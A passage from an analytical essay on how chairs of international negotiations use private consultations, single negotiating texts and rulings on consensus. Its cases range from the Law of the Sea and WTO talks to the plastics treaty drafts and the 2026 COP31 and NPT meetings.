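The smallest meeting is the "confessional", in which the chair or a facilitator meets privately with one or a few delegations to learn each state's bottom line, though delegations have reasons to exaggerate it. Nobody keeps an official record. Other states learn the outcome only through the chair's reports and drafts, and they cannot tell who asked for what.

In climate talks, "friends of the chair" usually means a few delegates whom the chair calls together to try out a compromise. The chair finds out whether opponents can accept the same wording, and the delegates take the result back to the full group. At the WTO, a friend of the chair can also be one person who holds confessionals on the chair's behalf and reports back. South Centre has called for clear rules on how chairs choose such people and what those people may do.

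A WTO "green room" is larger, usually with 24 to 30 members, including the major developed countries, the big developing countries and the coordinators of the main developing-country groups. It lets the chair see what governments will concede in front of each other, which is not possible in a confessional. At Cancún, after the EU offered to drop some of the Singapore issues, Malaysia and India reportedly became more flexible too. Ministers take the result back to their groups, the chair reports to a meeting of all heads of delegation, and a formal session then adopts or rejects the text.

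With ministerial pairs, the chair sends ministers out to the delegations instead of calling delegations in. Patricia Espinosa, president of the 2010 UN climate conference, which was also in Cancún, appointed five pairs, including one from Australia and Bangladesh for finance and technology. She asked the ministers to find out where a balance might lie, but not to draft compromise wording or hold their own meetings, according to Chee (2010) in *COP President announces Ministerial inputs, assures transparent process*. When Pakistan asked how the ministers would report back, Espinosa said they would be in constant contact with the chairs of the formal working groups. Some delegations were still wary. The Philippines said that ministers could give political guidance to their own negotiators but not to other sovereign nations.

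The "Vienna setting" comes from the talks on the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safe handling and trade of living genetically modified organisms. In September 1999 the chair, Colombian environment minister Juan Mayr, held consultations in Vienna to revive the talks. Delegates sat with their negotiating groups instead of in alphabetical order, according to Third World Network. Each group had a chief speaker and an alternate, with advisers behind them. Mayr limited the last two days to concepts and possible solutions, and left the exact wording of the disputed provisions for later.

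According to Mayr's summary for the Convention on Biological Diversity, all the groups had agreed to this format. He could see what whole groups would accept, and the speakers could consult their members on the spot. The full conference still had to meet again to adopt the treaty. According to InforMEA's *Vienna Setting*, chairs now use the format late in other negotiations, with one or two people authorised to make a deal for each group.

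### What facilitators pass up to ministers

Ministers have time for only a few disputes, so what they discuss depends heavily on which issues facilitators settle beforehand and which they report as still open. In the flood-warning example, suppose the co-facilitators report that only the question of who pays is unresolved. Ministers will then bargain over money and may never discuss the five-year deadline, even if some delegations still dislike it.

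At the WTO's Cancún conference, Derbez appointed five ministers as facilitators. The rules of procedure did not provide for facilitators, but nobody objected. The facilitators could choose whom to consult and how. Yeo, who handled agriculture, brought the main rivals together two at a time before his group met. On the third day, Hong Kong's Henry Tang, who handled industrial tariffs, circulated drafts and saw delegations separately instead of holding a group meeting. That evening the facilitators sent their texts to Derbez, who combined them and took over the remaining talks.

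Khor argues that this made the facilitators "all powerful". He points out that about 70 developing countries had asked for more study of the Singapore issues before any negotiations, and that the revised draft left out their request. But the facilitators did not control the final draft. According to CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, Kenya's Mukhisa Kituyi, the facilitator for development, was frustrated by how little the draft contained on the subject.

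Climate facilitators typically show parties more of their drafting as they work. At COP30 in November 2025, one group's co-chairs asked for written submissions before preparing a draft decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 12 November 2025* (2025). In June 2026, co-facilitators on another item planned a paper "with no formal status", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 15 June 2026* (2026). Such a paper can still influence which options delegates discuss next.

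Some hosts look for good facilitators early. Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, France invited ministers to informal meetings where they talked in small groups, without negotiating text. According to Walker and Bluth's *Paving the Way for Consensus*, this helped France identify ministers who could later run talks on particular issues.

### Speed and exclusion

Large meetings leave little time for bargaining. When all the WTO's members discussed Derbez's draft, more than 115 countries spoke in about six hours, roughly three minutes each, and most repeated positions everyone already knew. Monheim (2015) writes in *The management of multilateral negotiations* that small groups in big negotiations often have 20 to 60 people. Walker and Bluth think states need such groups to trade concessions.

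States left out of a meeting bargain with less information and may not see a text until it is almost finished. South Centre adds that they have no formal way to challenge how a chair runs an informal meeting. One developing-country diplomat interviewed for Kwa's *Power Politics in the WTO* (2003) said it was often difficult to reopen a debate once a green room had settled it. Kwa is a critic of the WTO and most of her interviewees were anonymous, but GAO also found frustration and confusion among members at Cancún.

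Under consensus, excluded states can block the result. At the WTO's 1999 conference in Seattle, the organisers left Kenya, which represented the African Group, out of the small meetings. The group announced that it would "not be able to join the consensus", and the conference failed, though it had many other problems. The risk of being blocked gives chairs a practical reason, besides fairness, to include more states.

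However, the veto offers less protection than it appears to. B. L. Das, a former Indian trade ambassador quoted by Kwa, said that developing countries often oppose a proposal almost to the end and then fall "sullenly silent" when pressure on their governments becomes too strong.

One response is to keep the small meetings but make them more open. In 2000 Kåre Bryn, who chaired the WTO's General Council, said members should know about small consultations in advance, those with an interest should be able to give their views, and the chair should report the outcome to everyone quickly. He also said nobody should assume that one member speaks for another without the other's agreement. At the 2001 conference in Doha, facilitators reported daily, and only six of the 22 ministers in the green room came from developed countries. Nigeria's trade minister said Africa was satisfied with the process.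 Khor disagrees and says the drafting at Doha was still closed to most members.

Better representation does not always make agreement easier. In the last green room at Cancún, Botswana spoke for a coalition of some 90 countries, which had told it during the break to refuse all four Singapore issues. The states outside had a say, but their representative could not bargain. The Vienna setting reduces this problem because a speaker can turn round and ask the group for a new mandate while the talks continue.

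## The chair's text

Private meetings can show a chair what delegations might accept, but states can adopt only a written text. In a large negotiation, many delegations propose their own wording, and whoever combines it into one draft chooses which proposals to include, how to phrase them and which disputes to leave open.

### How one draft replaces many

The plastics treaty talks have gone through nearly every stage of this process. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution. The committee has mostly worked by consensus, because members have never agreed on the voting clause in its draft rules.

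Drafting usually starts with a compilation, which puts every proposal side by side. No party can complain of being left out, but delegates can't negotiate from such a text for long. The plastics committee had a compilation when it met in Busan, South Korea, in November 2024, according to the session report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

A rolling text comes next. It is a bracketed draft like the one in the flood-warning example, and it tends to grow because any delegation can add words but removing them takes everyone's agreement. In August 2025 the plastics secretariat assembled the work of four groups into one such text. Delegates had inserted new paragraphs numbered "4 bis" and "4 ter" in the preamble (UNEP, 2025). One of the groups' co-chairs called the result a "Christmas tree", with brackets even in the titles of articles, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary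 report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025).

A chair can circulate an informal paper, often called a non-paper. It has no official status, so delegates can discuss it without committing themselves, and the chair can drop it without much embarrassment. Before the 2024 plastics treaty talks in Busan, the negotiating committee's chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, wrote a non-paper that suggested wording only where he saw "sufficient convergence" (IISD, 2024).

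A chair's text usually covers the whole agreement, including points on which delegates are still far apart. Luis Vayas Valdivieso, who chaired the UN plastics treaty negotiations, issued one on 1 December 2024, near the end of the Busan session, and the negotiating committee agreed to use it as the starting point for its next session.

In the last stage, the chair makes a final offer and tells delegates there will be no more changes. Delegates can still refuse it. India blocked the chair's text of the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, and objections stopped the cover decision in Antalya in 2026.

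The chair's control over the wording grows at each stage, from a compilation, where she makes almost no choices, to a final offer, where she makes all of them.

### Why a single draft changes the bargaining

Suppose the chair of the five-state pollution talks writes a limit of 3 into her text. State A asks her to lower it to 2, and the other four object. State E asks her to raise it to 4, and A objects. If the states have accepted her text as their starting point, the limit stays at 3, although that is nobody's ideal. Each state has to persuade the others to change the chair's draft, rather than to accept its own proposal as it would with a compilation.

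Any state can still reject the whole text, since a draft has no legal force. But it then loses everything else in the text, which is a lot to give up if the agreement covers fifty subjects and the state dislikes one.

The draft also helps states coordinate. All five would accept anything from 2 to 4, but they may keep arguing because no number in that range stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an outcome that people settle on because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it. Putting a number in the chair's text makes it stand out in this way.

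Governments also find it easier to give way to a chair than to a rival. If A's minister accepts a number that E proposed, her critics at home can say that she lost to E. If the same number comes from the chair, she can call it a compromise.

All these advantages depend on states agreeing to work from the draft, so states that dislike it often attack its status before they discuss any of its articles.

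### Three types of tactic

Odell (2005), in *Chairing a WTO Negotiation*, sorts WTO chairs' mediation tactics into three types. The most passive are observation, diagnosis and communication, in which the chair listens, works out where the obstacles are and carries messages. With formulation tactics, she makes her own proposal, such as a draft or a way of framing the issue. Chairs occasionally use directive or manipulative tactics, which put pressure on delegations, for example by setting a deadline or going over an ambassador's head to the minister.

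Odell, a political scientist, argues that each type creates its own dilemmas. He thinks the way chairs use each type may significantly affect whether members agree, who gains and how legitimate the WTO seems.

The preparations for two WTO conferences show how a chair's drafting can affect the outcome. Before Seattle in 1999, the chair of the General Council, Tanzania's Ali Mchumo, sent out a long draft full of members' competing proposals in brackets. Ministers could not get through it, and the conference failed. Before Doha in 2001, Hong Kong's Stuart Harbinson held the same post and wrote a much shorter draft with hardly any brackets. Ministers changed it in places and adopted a declaration.

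This suggests that the drafts mattered, but they were not the only difference. The United States and the EU were closer to each other before Doha, and after the attacks of 11 September many governments badly wanted a success. Harbinson's method also had a drawback, because a clean draft hides disagreement from ministers, and states whose objections were left out have to raise them again. One delegate told Kwa that developing countries had taken part in the preparations and "have simply been ignored".

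### The Law of the Sea

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea opened in 1973 to negotiate a treaty on almost every use of the oceans, including fishing, navigation and mining on the deep seabed. States agreed not to vote on substance until they had exhausted efforts at consensus. After a long session in Caracas in 1974, they had many rival proposals but no common text.

In Geneva in the spring of 1975, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, president of the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, got delegates to let the chairs of the three main committees write a negotiating text. Paul Engo of Cameroon wrote the part on seabed mining, Reynaldo Galindo Pohl of El Salvador the part on coastal waters, straits and fishing, and Alexander Yankov of Bulgaria the part on pollution and research. They issued their "informal single negotiating text" on the last day of the session, and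 Amerasinghe later added a part on settling disputes. He called the text a "procedural device" that committed nobody and did not represent an accepted compromise.

The three chairs did not have to show that anyone had agreed to their texts. Galindo Pohl could draw on articles from an informal group of leading delegates under Norway's Jens Evensen, but Engo had less to work with. Industrial countries wanted companies to mine the seabed under licence, while developing countries wanted an international authority to control the mining and do much of it itself. Engo's text was much closer to the developing countries' position.

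The chairs revised the text in 1976 and merged its parts in 1977. That year Engo rewrote the mining articles after Evensen had led talks on a compromise, and the chief US delegate, Elliot Richardson, called the result "fundamentally unacceptable". In 1978 the conference barred the president and committee chairs from changing the text alone. Changes had to come out of the negotiations or win wide support in plenary, and the president and chairs had to revise the text as a team.

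Much of Galindo Pohl's part survived. The 12-mile territorial sea, the 200-mile economic zone and the right of ships to pass through straits were all in the 1975 text and remain in the 1982 convention. The mining part was rewritten repeatedly. It was the main reason the United States voted against the convention, and states changed its central terms again in 1994, before the treaty entered into force. The single text therefore worked well where delegates had already done much of the bargaining, but much less well where a chair had to choose between two camps.

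### The Dunkel draft

The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which created the WTO, began in 1986 and was due to end in Brussels in December 1990, but the talks broke down there over farm subsidies. Arthur Dunkel, the Swiss Director-General of GATT (the WTO's predecessor), also chaired the committee that oversaw the talks between ministerial meetings. On 20 December 1991 he put forward a complete draft agreement of more than 400 pages.

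Negotiators had already settled much of the draft in their groups. Dunkel and the group chairs decided the points that remained open. On agriculture, for example, the draft would have made governments cut their spending on export subsidies by 36% and the quantity of subsidised exports by 24%. The one large gap was the countries' lists of tariff cuts and service commitments, which the chairs could not write for them.

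The European Community's governments rejected the farm section but not the whole draft. In January 1992 the negotiators agreed to keep working from Dunkel's text and to consider changes to it separately. Any change would need general agreement, so the Community had to bargain for particular amendments. In November 1992, at Blair House in Washington, it got the United States to accept a cut of 21% instead of 24% in the quantity of subsidised exports, and to exempt some direct payments to farmers. The talks ended in December 1993 under Dunkel's successor, Peter Sutherland.

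Most of the draft's rules survived. The section on intellectual property was adopted almost unchanged, although India and others had strongly opposed patents on medicines and had to settle for a delay of up to ten years. Governments also kept the planned Multilateral Trade Organization but renamed it the World Trade Organization. A single text puts the burden on all objectors, but that burden was much lighter for the European Community than for India, because there could be no agreement without the Community.

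### Two drafts in Geneva

The plastics committee met again in Geneva from 5 to 15 August 2025, with 183 states present. Its main dispute was about the words "full life cycle of plastic" in the resolution that created it. Many states think the life cycle starts with production, so the treaty should limit how much plastic the world makes. Others, including Saudi Arabia and other oil producers, say production is outside the mandate. The Busan drafting left this open. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) reported that, late in that session, one draft article on production offered a choice between no article and a global target to reduce production.

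For eight days, delegates in Geneva worked in contact groups and informal meetings, and these mostly asked for more time. On the morning of 13 August, with two days left, the groups closed and their co-chairs told delegates that Vayas would issue a new text. He issued it that afternoon. In his covering letter to *Chair's Draft Text Proposal* (Vayas Valdivieso, 2025), he wrote that he had meant to show the text to the regional groups first, but adding the contact groups' work had delayed him.

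Vayas's draft had no article on scope and none on production. Its objective no longer mentioned the full life cycle. Each party "should" take measures "as appropriate" on harmful plastic products, and he had removed the references to chemicals of concern. Some delegates had already questioned the point of an article that only noted countries' ability to take national measures, since countries could do that without a treaty.

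Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that delegates raised more than a dozen points of order and that several called the draft "unacceptable". Panama's Juan Carlos Monterrey said that most countries' red lines "were not only expunged, they were spat on". India thought the draft was a "good enough" starting point, and China supported the chair's plan. Saudi Arabia called it a milestone but questioned the lack of a scope article, according to Health Policy Watch. Vayas had left out both disputed articles. This favored the opponents of production limits, though it may have looked even-handed, because limits needed an article to create them and leaving it out was nearly as good for opponents as an explicit exclusion.

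The next day, a group of about 15 countries, led by Chile and Japan, worked behind closed doors on a package covering production, finance, plastic products and decision-making. One delegate said these were the first really constructive talks of the meeting. At 12.48 am on 15 August, Vayas issued a second draft, *Chair's Revised Text Proposal* (Vayas Valdivieso, 2025). It put the full life cycle back in the objective and chemicals of concern back in the article on products, and it restored many brackets. It still had no article on production, but its preamble described current levels of production and consumption as "unsustainable".

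Norway thought this version was more balanced, and Senegal said it could be a sound basis for further work. The Arab Group insisted that many groups had rejected it, and Japan regretted that it did not adequately reflect the small group's results. At a plenary that began at 6.12 am, Vayas said he was not proposing further negotiations and confirmed that neither draft would go into the meeting's report. The meeting ended without agreement on which of four versions of the treaty to use.

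### Why the drafts failed

Vayas released his first draft too early for the groups that were still negotiating and too late for governments to study it and ask for changes. The finance group, for instance, had just welcomed a simplified text from its own co-chairs, and a delegate said it was "jarring" to see the chair's draft replace it. The Law of the Sea chairs and Dunkel, by contrast, issued their drafts at the end of a session or just before a holiday, so nobody had to accept or refuse them immediately. Vayas had done the same in Busan, and that text became the basis for the next session.

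Trust was also low. Even before Geneva, some delegates had doubted Vayas's ability to guide the talks and thought the Busan text had ignored their work in the groups. A leaked Danish draft similarly damaged trust in the host at the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen. The conservation union IUCN accepted in *Global Plastics Treaty talks hit setback* (2025) that a chair may propose new text, but argued that the text must stay within the committee's mandate. The states disagree about what the mandate covers, so that test does little to settle whether the chair's text was acceptable here.

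The Law of the Sea negotiations suggest that a text can survive even if states see it as partisan, as long as they have years to revise it and can restrain its author. Vayas had too little time to amend his draft and no agreed way to do so.

The largest problem was the text's content. A chair who worries about a veto from the least ambitious states is tempted to remove whatever they call a red line. This works in the five-state example, where even E prefers a weak limit to none. In Geneva, the more ambitious states were also willing to reject a text. They feared that a weak treaty would lock in the status quo for decades, so some preferred further negotiation to a treaty on waste alone.

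When Vayas moved his second draft towards one side, he gained support there, but the Arab Group remained opposed. Australia said that countries' hardline positions "leave no pathway for agreement". If those positions were real limits rather than bargaining claims, no draft could have succeeded. Better timing would have avoided some of the anger, but probably not the disagreement about production.

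### A new chair and an "Aid to Negotiations"

The committee had no chair for four months before it elected Julio Cordano, a Chilean diplomat, on 7 February 2026 (Eco-Business, *Chile’s Julio Cordano elected chair of UN plastic pollution treaty talks*). He moved more slowly at first than Vayas had at the end of his time as chair. In April he proposed that delegates discuss the ideas behind each proposal before turning them into clear text (IISD, *Plastic Pollution INC Chair Outlines Methodology to Make Progress*, 2026). Heads of delegation met informally in Nairobi from 30 June to 3 July.

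On 8 August he published an "Aid to Negotiations". It looked like a draft treaty, but he described it as an informal document that nobody had negotiated or agreed, with brackets where views still differed, as AFP reported in Premium Beauty News' *Plastic pollution* (2026). He had told delegates that it would "serve as a basis for our forthcoming discussions", according to IISD's *Chair of Plastic Pollution Treaty Talks Updates on Intersessional Progress* (2026).

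Cordano called the text a "no surprises" document and left out the compromise ideas that countries had put forward at the informal meetings, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New Global Plastics Treaty ‘Aid To Negotiations’ risks watering down ambition* (2026). This avoided Vayas's mistake of surprising delegates, but it also kept the text close to what they had already refused. Richard Thompson, the marine biologist who coined the term "microplastics", told AFP that the text was extremely similar to the 2025 draft and, "if anything", slightly weaker.

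Heads of delegation met again in Bangkok in late September, and around the end of November Cordano issued a revised version. It has an article on scope, which the texts from Busan and Geneva lacked.

| Draft | Wording on scope and production |
|---|---|
| Busan, late 2024 | No scope article in the chair's text. Production article with two options: no article, or a global target to reduce production |
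| Geneva, 13 August 2025 | No article on either. Full life cycle missing from the objective |
| Geneva, 15 August 2025 | No article on either. Full life cycle back in the objective; preamble describes current production levels as unsustainable |
| Aid to Negotiations, August 2026 | Concentrates on products and waste and avoids limits on production |
| Revised Aid, around 30 November 2026 | Scope refers to the full life cycle but also has wording that excludes production, or at least production levels |

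Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* quotes the new scope article as saying that the treaty "does not apply to hydrocarbons and their derivatives". The article also excludes "[levels of] production of [monomers and] plastic polymers in primary forms", meaning raw plastic not yet made into products. As quoted, the article rules out a cap on production whether or not delegates keep "levels of", but the treaty might still regulate how countries make raw plastic only if those words stay. In KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, the Associated Press describes the wording more loosely, as something delegates could use if they decide on an exclusion.

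### Whose compromise?

Critics say Cordano has sided with the least ambitious states. GAIA, an alliance of waste campaign groups, wrote to him that his August paper was "not a neutral facilitation document" and that its choices consistently favoured the lowest common denominator. It objected that he had passed over proposals with broad support and used wording from the drafts that failed in Geneva. Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency said the revised paper "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list".

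There is some evidence for this. In the summer of 2026, US diplomats sent other governments a memo asking for a treaty focused on waste, with a clause letting countries take any measures they thought necessary for national security. The Washington Post published details of the memo, according to Renewable Matter's *Plastics treaty, Cordano presents aid to negotiations but disappoints science*. The revised paper includes an option for such a clause. However, delegates had already discussed a national security exclusion in Geneva in 2025, so Cordano may simply have recorded an existing proposal.

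The paper also includes provisions the other side wants. It has a new fund, and it lists chemicals of concern as one possible reason for phasing out a product, a criterion the plastics industry opposes. Both provisions are in brackets.

Cordano argues in his defence that everybody has to be able to accept the final treaty. He told Mongabay (2026) that nobody can dictate a solution to plastic pollution. About 100 countries want the treaty to deal with the growth in production, and his critics often cite such numbers. But the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit on production, and either could block one.

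This defence explains why he cannot write in a cap on production, but not why the text should exclude production, since the EU has said that it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste. By his own standard, wording that the EU would block is no more useful than wording that Saudi Arabia would block. Senegal's delegate, Cheikh Ndiaye Sylla, suggested using the original resolution to define the scope. That would leave the argument about production for later meetings, which may be why neither side has accepted it.

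The committee's next formal session is in Nairobi from 13 to 24 March 2027, after more closed consultations in January and February, according to Trash Hero's *One Year Since the Plastics Treaty Talks Collapsed. Has Anything Changed?* (2026). Youngman's main worry about the August paper was that it would become the starting point "simply because it is the document on the table". If delegates start from the revised version, the countries that want production limits will need their opponents' consent to remove the exclusion. They could insist on putting the whole sentence in brackets, but they would then spend their time in Nairobi getting back to a text that doesn't mention production.

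## Declaring that consensus exists

A draft becomes a decision when the chair asks whether anyone objects, hears nothing and brings down the gavel. This can take only a few seconds, but the chair decides when to ask, how long to wait, whom to call on first, and whether an angry speech is an objection or just a complaint for the record. If she expects an objection, she can adopt the text anyway, hold it back, or put it to the meeting and let it fail if someone objects.

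### Adopting over a protest

On the last night of the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, Bolivia's delegate, Pablo Solón, told the plenary that his government rejected the main texts as far too weak and that there was no consensus to adopt them. No other country joined Bolivia in blocking them. Patricia Espinosa, the conference president, ruled that consensus did not give any one country a veto. She said the conference report would record Bolivia's position, then adopted the texts to loud applause.

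Under the usual definition of consensus, Espinosa was wrong, because Bolivia had clearly objected. The best argument for her ruling is that the climate convention does not define consensus, and that the UN Legal Counsel's phrase "general agreement" might allow for one dissenter. The other parties also supported her case by treating the texts as valid afterwards. Bolivia talked of going to the International Court of Justice, but no court ever ruled on the dispute. Bolivia could also have appealed to the plenary, but it had no allies to help it outvote the chair.

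Overriding Russia had more serious consequences. At the end of the 2012 conference in Doha, the president, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah of Qatar, gavelled through a series of decisions in quick succession while Russia's delegate was trying to get the floor. One of them extended the Kyoto Protocol to 2020. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had large stocks of unused emission permits, and the new rules limited what countries could do with them. When the delegate got to speak, he protested that the president had ignored him. Al-Attiyah said the report would reflect the objection and let the decisions stand.

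Six months later, in Bonn, the same three countries refused to approve the agenda of the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, one of the convention's two permanent bodies, unless it included an item on how the parties make decisions. The body did no substantive work for two weeks, although other talks in Bonn went ahead. Although Russia could not undo the Doha decisions, it could veto the next agenda, as can any other state that a chair overrides. The parties later put decision-making on the agenda of the conference itself, but they still have not resolved the issue.

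At the 2024 climate talks in Baku, the conference president, Mukhtar Babayev of Azerbaijan, adopted a goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035. Delegates were already applauding when India's Chandni Raina took the floor. She said India had asked to speak before the decision and opposed the adoption, which she called stage-managed, but the goal stood.

The legal position was less clear than in Cancún. Under the climate secretariat's guide, an objection has to come at the moment of adoption, and Raina spoke slightly later. But that rule makes sense only if the chair gives states a chance to object. If Babayev knew that India wanted the floor, he can hardly treat its silence as consent. The dispute over finance continued at the Bonn talks in June 2025, which opened more than a day late because a group that includes India wanted a new agenda item on developed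 countries' duty to provide money. India and its allies might have pushed for this however the decision was adopted, since they thought the sum was far too small.

Something similar happened at Belém, in Brazil, in November 2025. The president, André Corrêa do Lago, had already approved several important texts when Colombia objected, according to Devex's *The 3 big outcomes of COP30's final plenary*. Drilled's *COP30 wrap* describes how Colombia wanted wording on a fossil fuel phaseout and said the president had overlooked it in the rush to adopt the agreement. Eco-Business' *Global climate talks end with adaptation disagreements and no fossil fuel pledge* reports that Corrêa do Lago suspended the meeting after gavelling through most of the main finance items. The cover decision survived. Gavelling a decision through quickly is easier to defend than a ruling like Espinosa's because the chair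 can say he saw no one asking to speak, but for the same reason it leaves the overruled state feeling cheated as well as outvoted.

The president of the 2015 Paris conference, Laurent Fabius, avoided an objection by changing the text just before adoption. The final draft of the Paris Agreement said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission targets, where earlier drafts had "should". The US government thought "shall" would create a legal duty requiring Senate approval, which it had no prospect of getting. After hurried talks in the hall, a secretariat official read out a list of technical corrections that included changing the word back to "should". Fabius asked for objections and almost at once brought down the gavel to adopt the agreement. Nicaragua, which had wanted to speak before the adoption, spoke afterwards.

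The official presented the change as a correction, so nobody had to treat it as a concession to the United States. But if one developing country had insisted on "shall", Fabius would have had to reopen the agreement or override that country in front of the whole conference.

### Keeping the draft back

In May 2026 Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's UN ambassador, presided over the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty's members meet every few years to review how it is working and try to adopt a final document by consensus. After four weeks of talks in New York, Viet had an eight-page draft. On 22 May he announced that consensus on it was not possible, and he chose not to put it forward or ask for objections.

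According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), Viet said that more than one section caused difficulties, but that a very important one was paragraph 15, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Anonymous diplomats said the United States insisted on keeping wording that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept this wording and objected that the draft had dropped an earlier version's condemnation of the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The two countries had been at odds since the first day, when the United States led a long protest against Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

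Viet told reporters that he had other options but chose this one because "I wanted to maintain my neutrality". He did not say what they were, but the problem with them is easy to see. If he had put the draft forward with paragraph 15, Iran would have had to object, and the world would have seen it block a text barring it from building nuclear weapons. If he had removed the paragraph, the United States would have objected. Either way, Viet would have been choosing which state took the blame. By withholding the draft, he could say that no state had blocked consensus.

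The drawback of Viet's approach was that it removed the pressure consensus puts on a state that dislikes a text, which normally has to object in public. Iran or the United States might have backed down at the last moment, since private threats are sometimes bluffs, but after four weeks of open quarrelling theirs probably were not.

The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without a final document. In 2015 the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Viet called a third failure "disastrous". The treaty's obligations remain in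 force without a final document, so the states that refused to compromise kept all of its protections.

### A shared presidency in Antalya

Türkiye and Australia both wanted to host the 2026 climate conference. They split the presidency between Kurum and Bowen only after a long stalemate, according to IISD's *Challenging COP 30 Talks Elude Consensus on Fossil Fuels, Deforestation*.

At about 1 am on 15 November, the two men opened a plenary on the plan for the second week (Kung, 2026, *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks*). Ministers would take up the main political disputes while technical talks continued on a few subjects. Kurum also planned a "Divan", a frank conversation among all the ministers in which they would not negotiate text.

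A draft cover decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), followed on 16 November. It contained much of what different groups had asked for. One paragraph acknowledged developed countries' historical responsibility for climate change, and another referred to a call for them to reach net zero emissions by 2030. The draft also mentioned fossil fuels, but in a paragraph about volatile energy markets.

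Chatterjee and Kung report that delegates then had no new text from Thursday 19 November until the early hours of Sunday 22 November, and that the presidency did not consult several developing-country groups in that time. Some delegates began to suspect that the presidency was talking only to developed countries.

On Saturday evening, according to the same account, the EU, some small island states and some of the least developed countries told the presidency they would reject any outcome that left out the "roadmap" for moving away from fossil fuels, a voluntary initiative that Brazil had launched as the previous president. Negotiators from the Arab Group, the Like-Minded Developing Countries (a bloc that includes India) and other groups then told the Australians to keep out anything that lacked consensus. The G77 and China took their case to the Turkish side, and one frustrated negotiator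 suggested that Türkiye should take over the negotiations. Sharing the presidency probably made the dispute worse, since each camp had two sets of officials to lobby and could not be sure who would decide the wording.

The final draft of the "Antalya Pact" reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. According to Das's *COP31 ends with no major deal* (2026), it also aimed to raise electricity's share of final energy use to 35% by 2035 and to expand carbon capture. But it did not mention fossil fuels. Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a group of oil producers led by Saudi Arabia and including Russia had blocked any reference to them. It also cites an Associated Press report that the draft recalled the whole of the 2023 Dubai agreement, which does call for a transition away from fossil fuels. The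 presidency may have hoped that the reference to Dubai would satisfy one side and the omission of fossil fuels would satisfy the other.

The draft disappointed developing countries too. It repeated a promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035 without giving a baseline, and the presidency had dropped a proposal for at least $120 billion a year. Vayas had run into the same problem with his first plastics draft in Geneva.

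### The closing plenary

Jen Iris Allan, who watched the final session, writes in The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) that delegates went into it knowing the pact would fail. Unlike Viet, Kurum put his text forward anyway. "Nobody got everything they wanted," he told them, as quoted in Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026), but he said everyone could find themselves in the text. He had barely started his introduction when the EU asked for the floor. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, speaking for the EU, said the draft "falls well short".

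Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, Ghana's environment minister, spoke next for the African Group. According to The COP Observatory, Kurum interrupted her after about a minute so that he could finish introducing the pact. The group raised a point of order, and Allan thought Kurum did not seem to know how to handle it. When Simon Stiell, the head of the climate secretariat, walked over to advise him, a live microphone picked up Kurum saying, "Simon, take your seat". The group's chair complained that the president had not shown respect to 54 countries and pointed out that the EU had just spoken freely.

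Kurum's interruption of the African Group was both unfair and tactically poor. The group disliked the pact's weakness on finance but could support it and was willing to help him. Better chairing probably would not have saved the text at this stage, since the EU had already made up its mind.

Accounts differ on how many countries objected. Winters and Bittle (2026), in *How COP31 became climate diplomacy's 'darkest moment'*, put the number at more than 90. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary, as relayed by The COP Observatory, lists the EU, Panama, Vanuatu, Belize, the Marshall Islands, Norway and a few others. It says the UK warned against a retreat from earlier agreements, whereas Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) says the UK rejected the pact. Øvrebø (2026), in the Norwegian overview *Dette skjedde på COP31*, helps explain the difference. It separates the countries that would not support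 the text from the UK and the group of least developed countries, which it lists as critics who said there was no consensus in the room.

The EU's 27 members and the five other countries in the Bulletin's list make 32, so a total of more than 90 is plausible only if it includes many countries that criticised the pact or said it lacked consensus without formally objecting. The number did not change the result, because one objection was enough, but it affected the argument about blame, since a text that 90 countries reject looks much worse than one that 32 reject.

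Kurum declared that the texts had not been adopted. He told the plenary that he would not propose a new text and later left the stage while delegates were still speaking, according to Reuters' *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal* (2026).

Kurum could in theory have adopted the pact over the objections, as Espinosa had. But she had overruled one country, whereas he faced the whole EU, Norway and several of the states most at risk from rising seas. The objection also came before he asked for adoption, so he could not claim to have missed it. Suspending the meeting for more talks was risky too, because delegations were leaving and the presidency worried about losing a quorum. A milder option was to publish the text as the presidency's own declaration, which would not have needed consensus. One developing-country negotiator had suggested this the night before.

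### What passed without the pact

The parties were deciding most subjects separately, so the failure did not end the conference's other work. Delegates in Antalya had already begun adopting uncontested texts at plenaries on the nights of 20 and 21 November. At the WTO's 2003 conference in Cancún, by contrast, the deadlock over the Singapore issues also ended the talks on agriculture.

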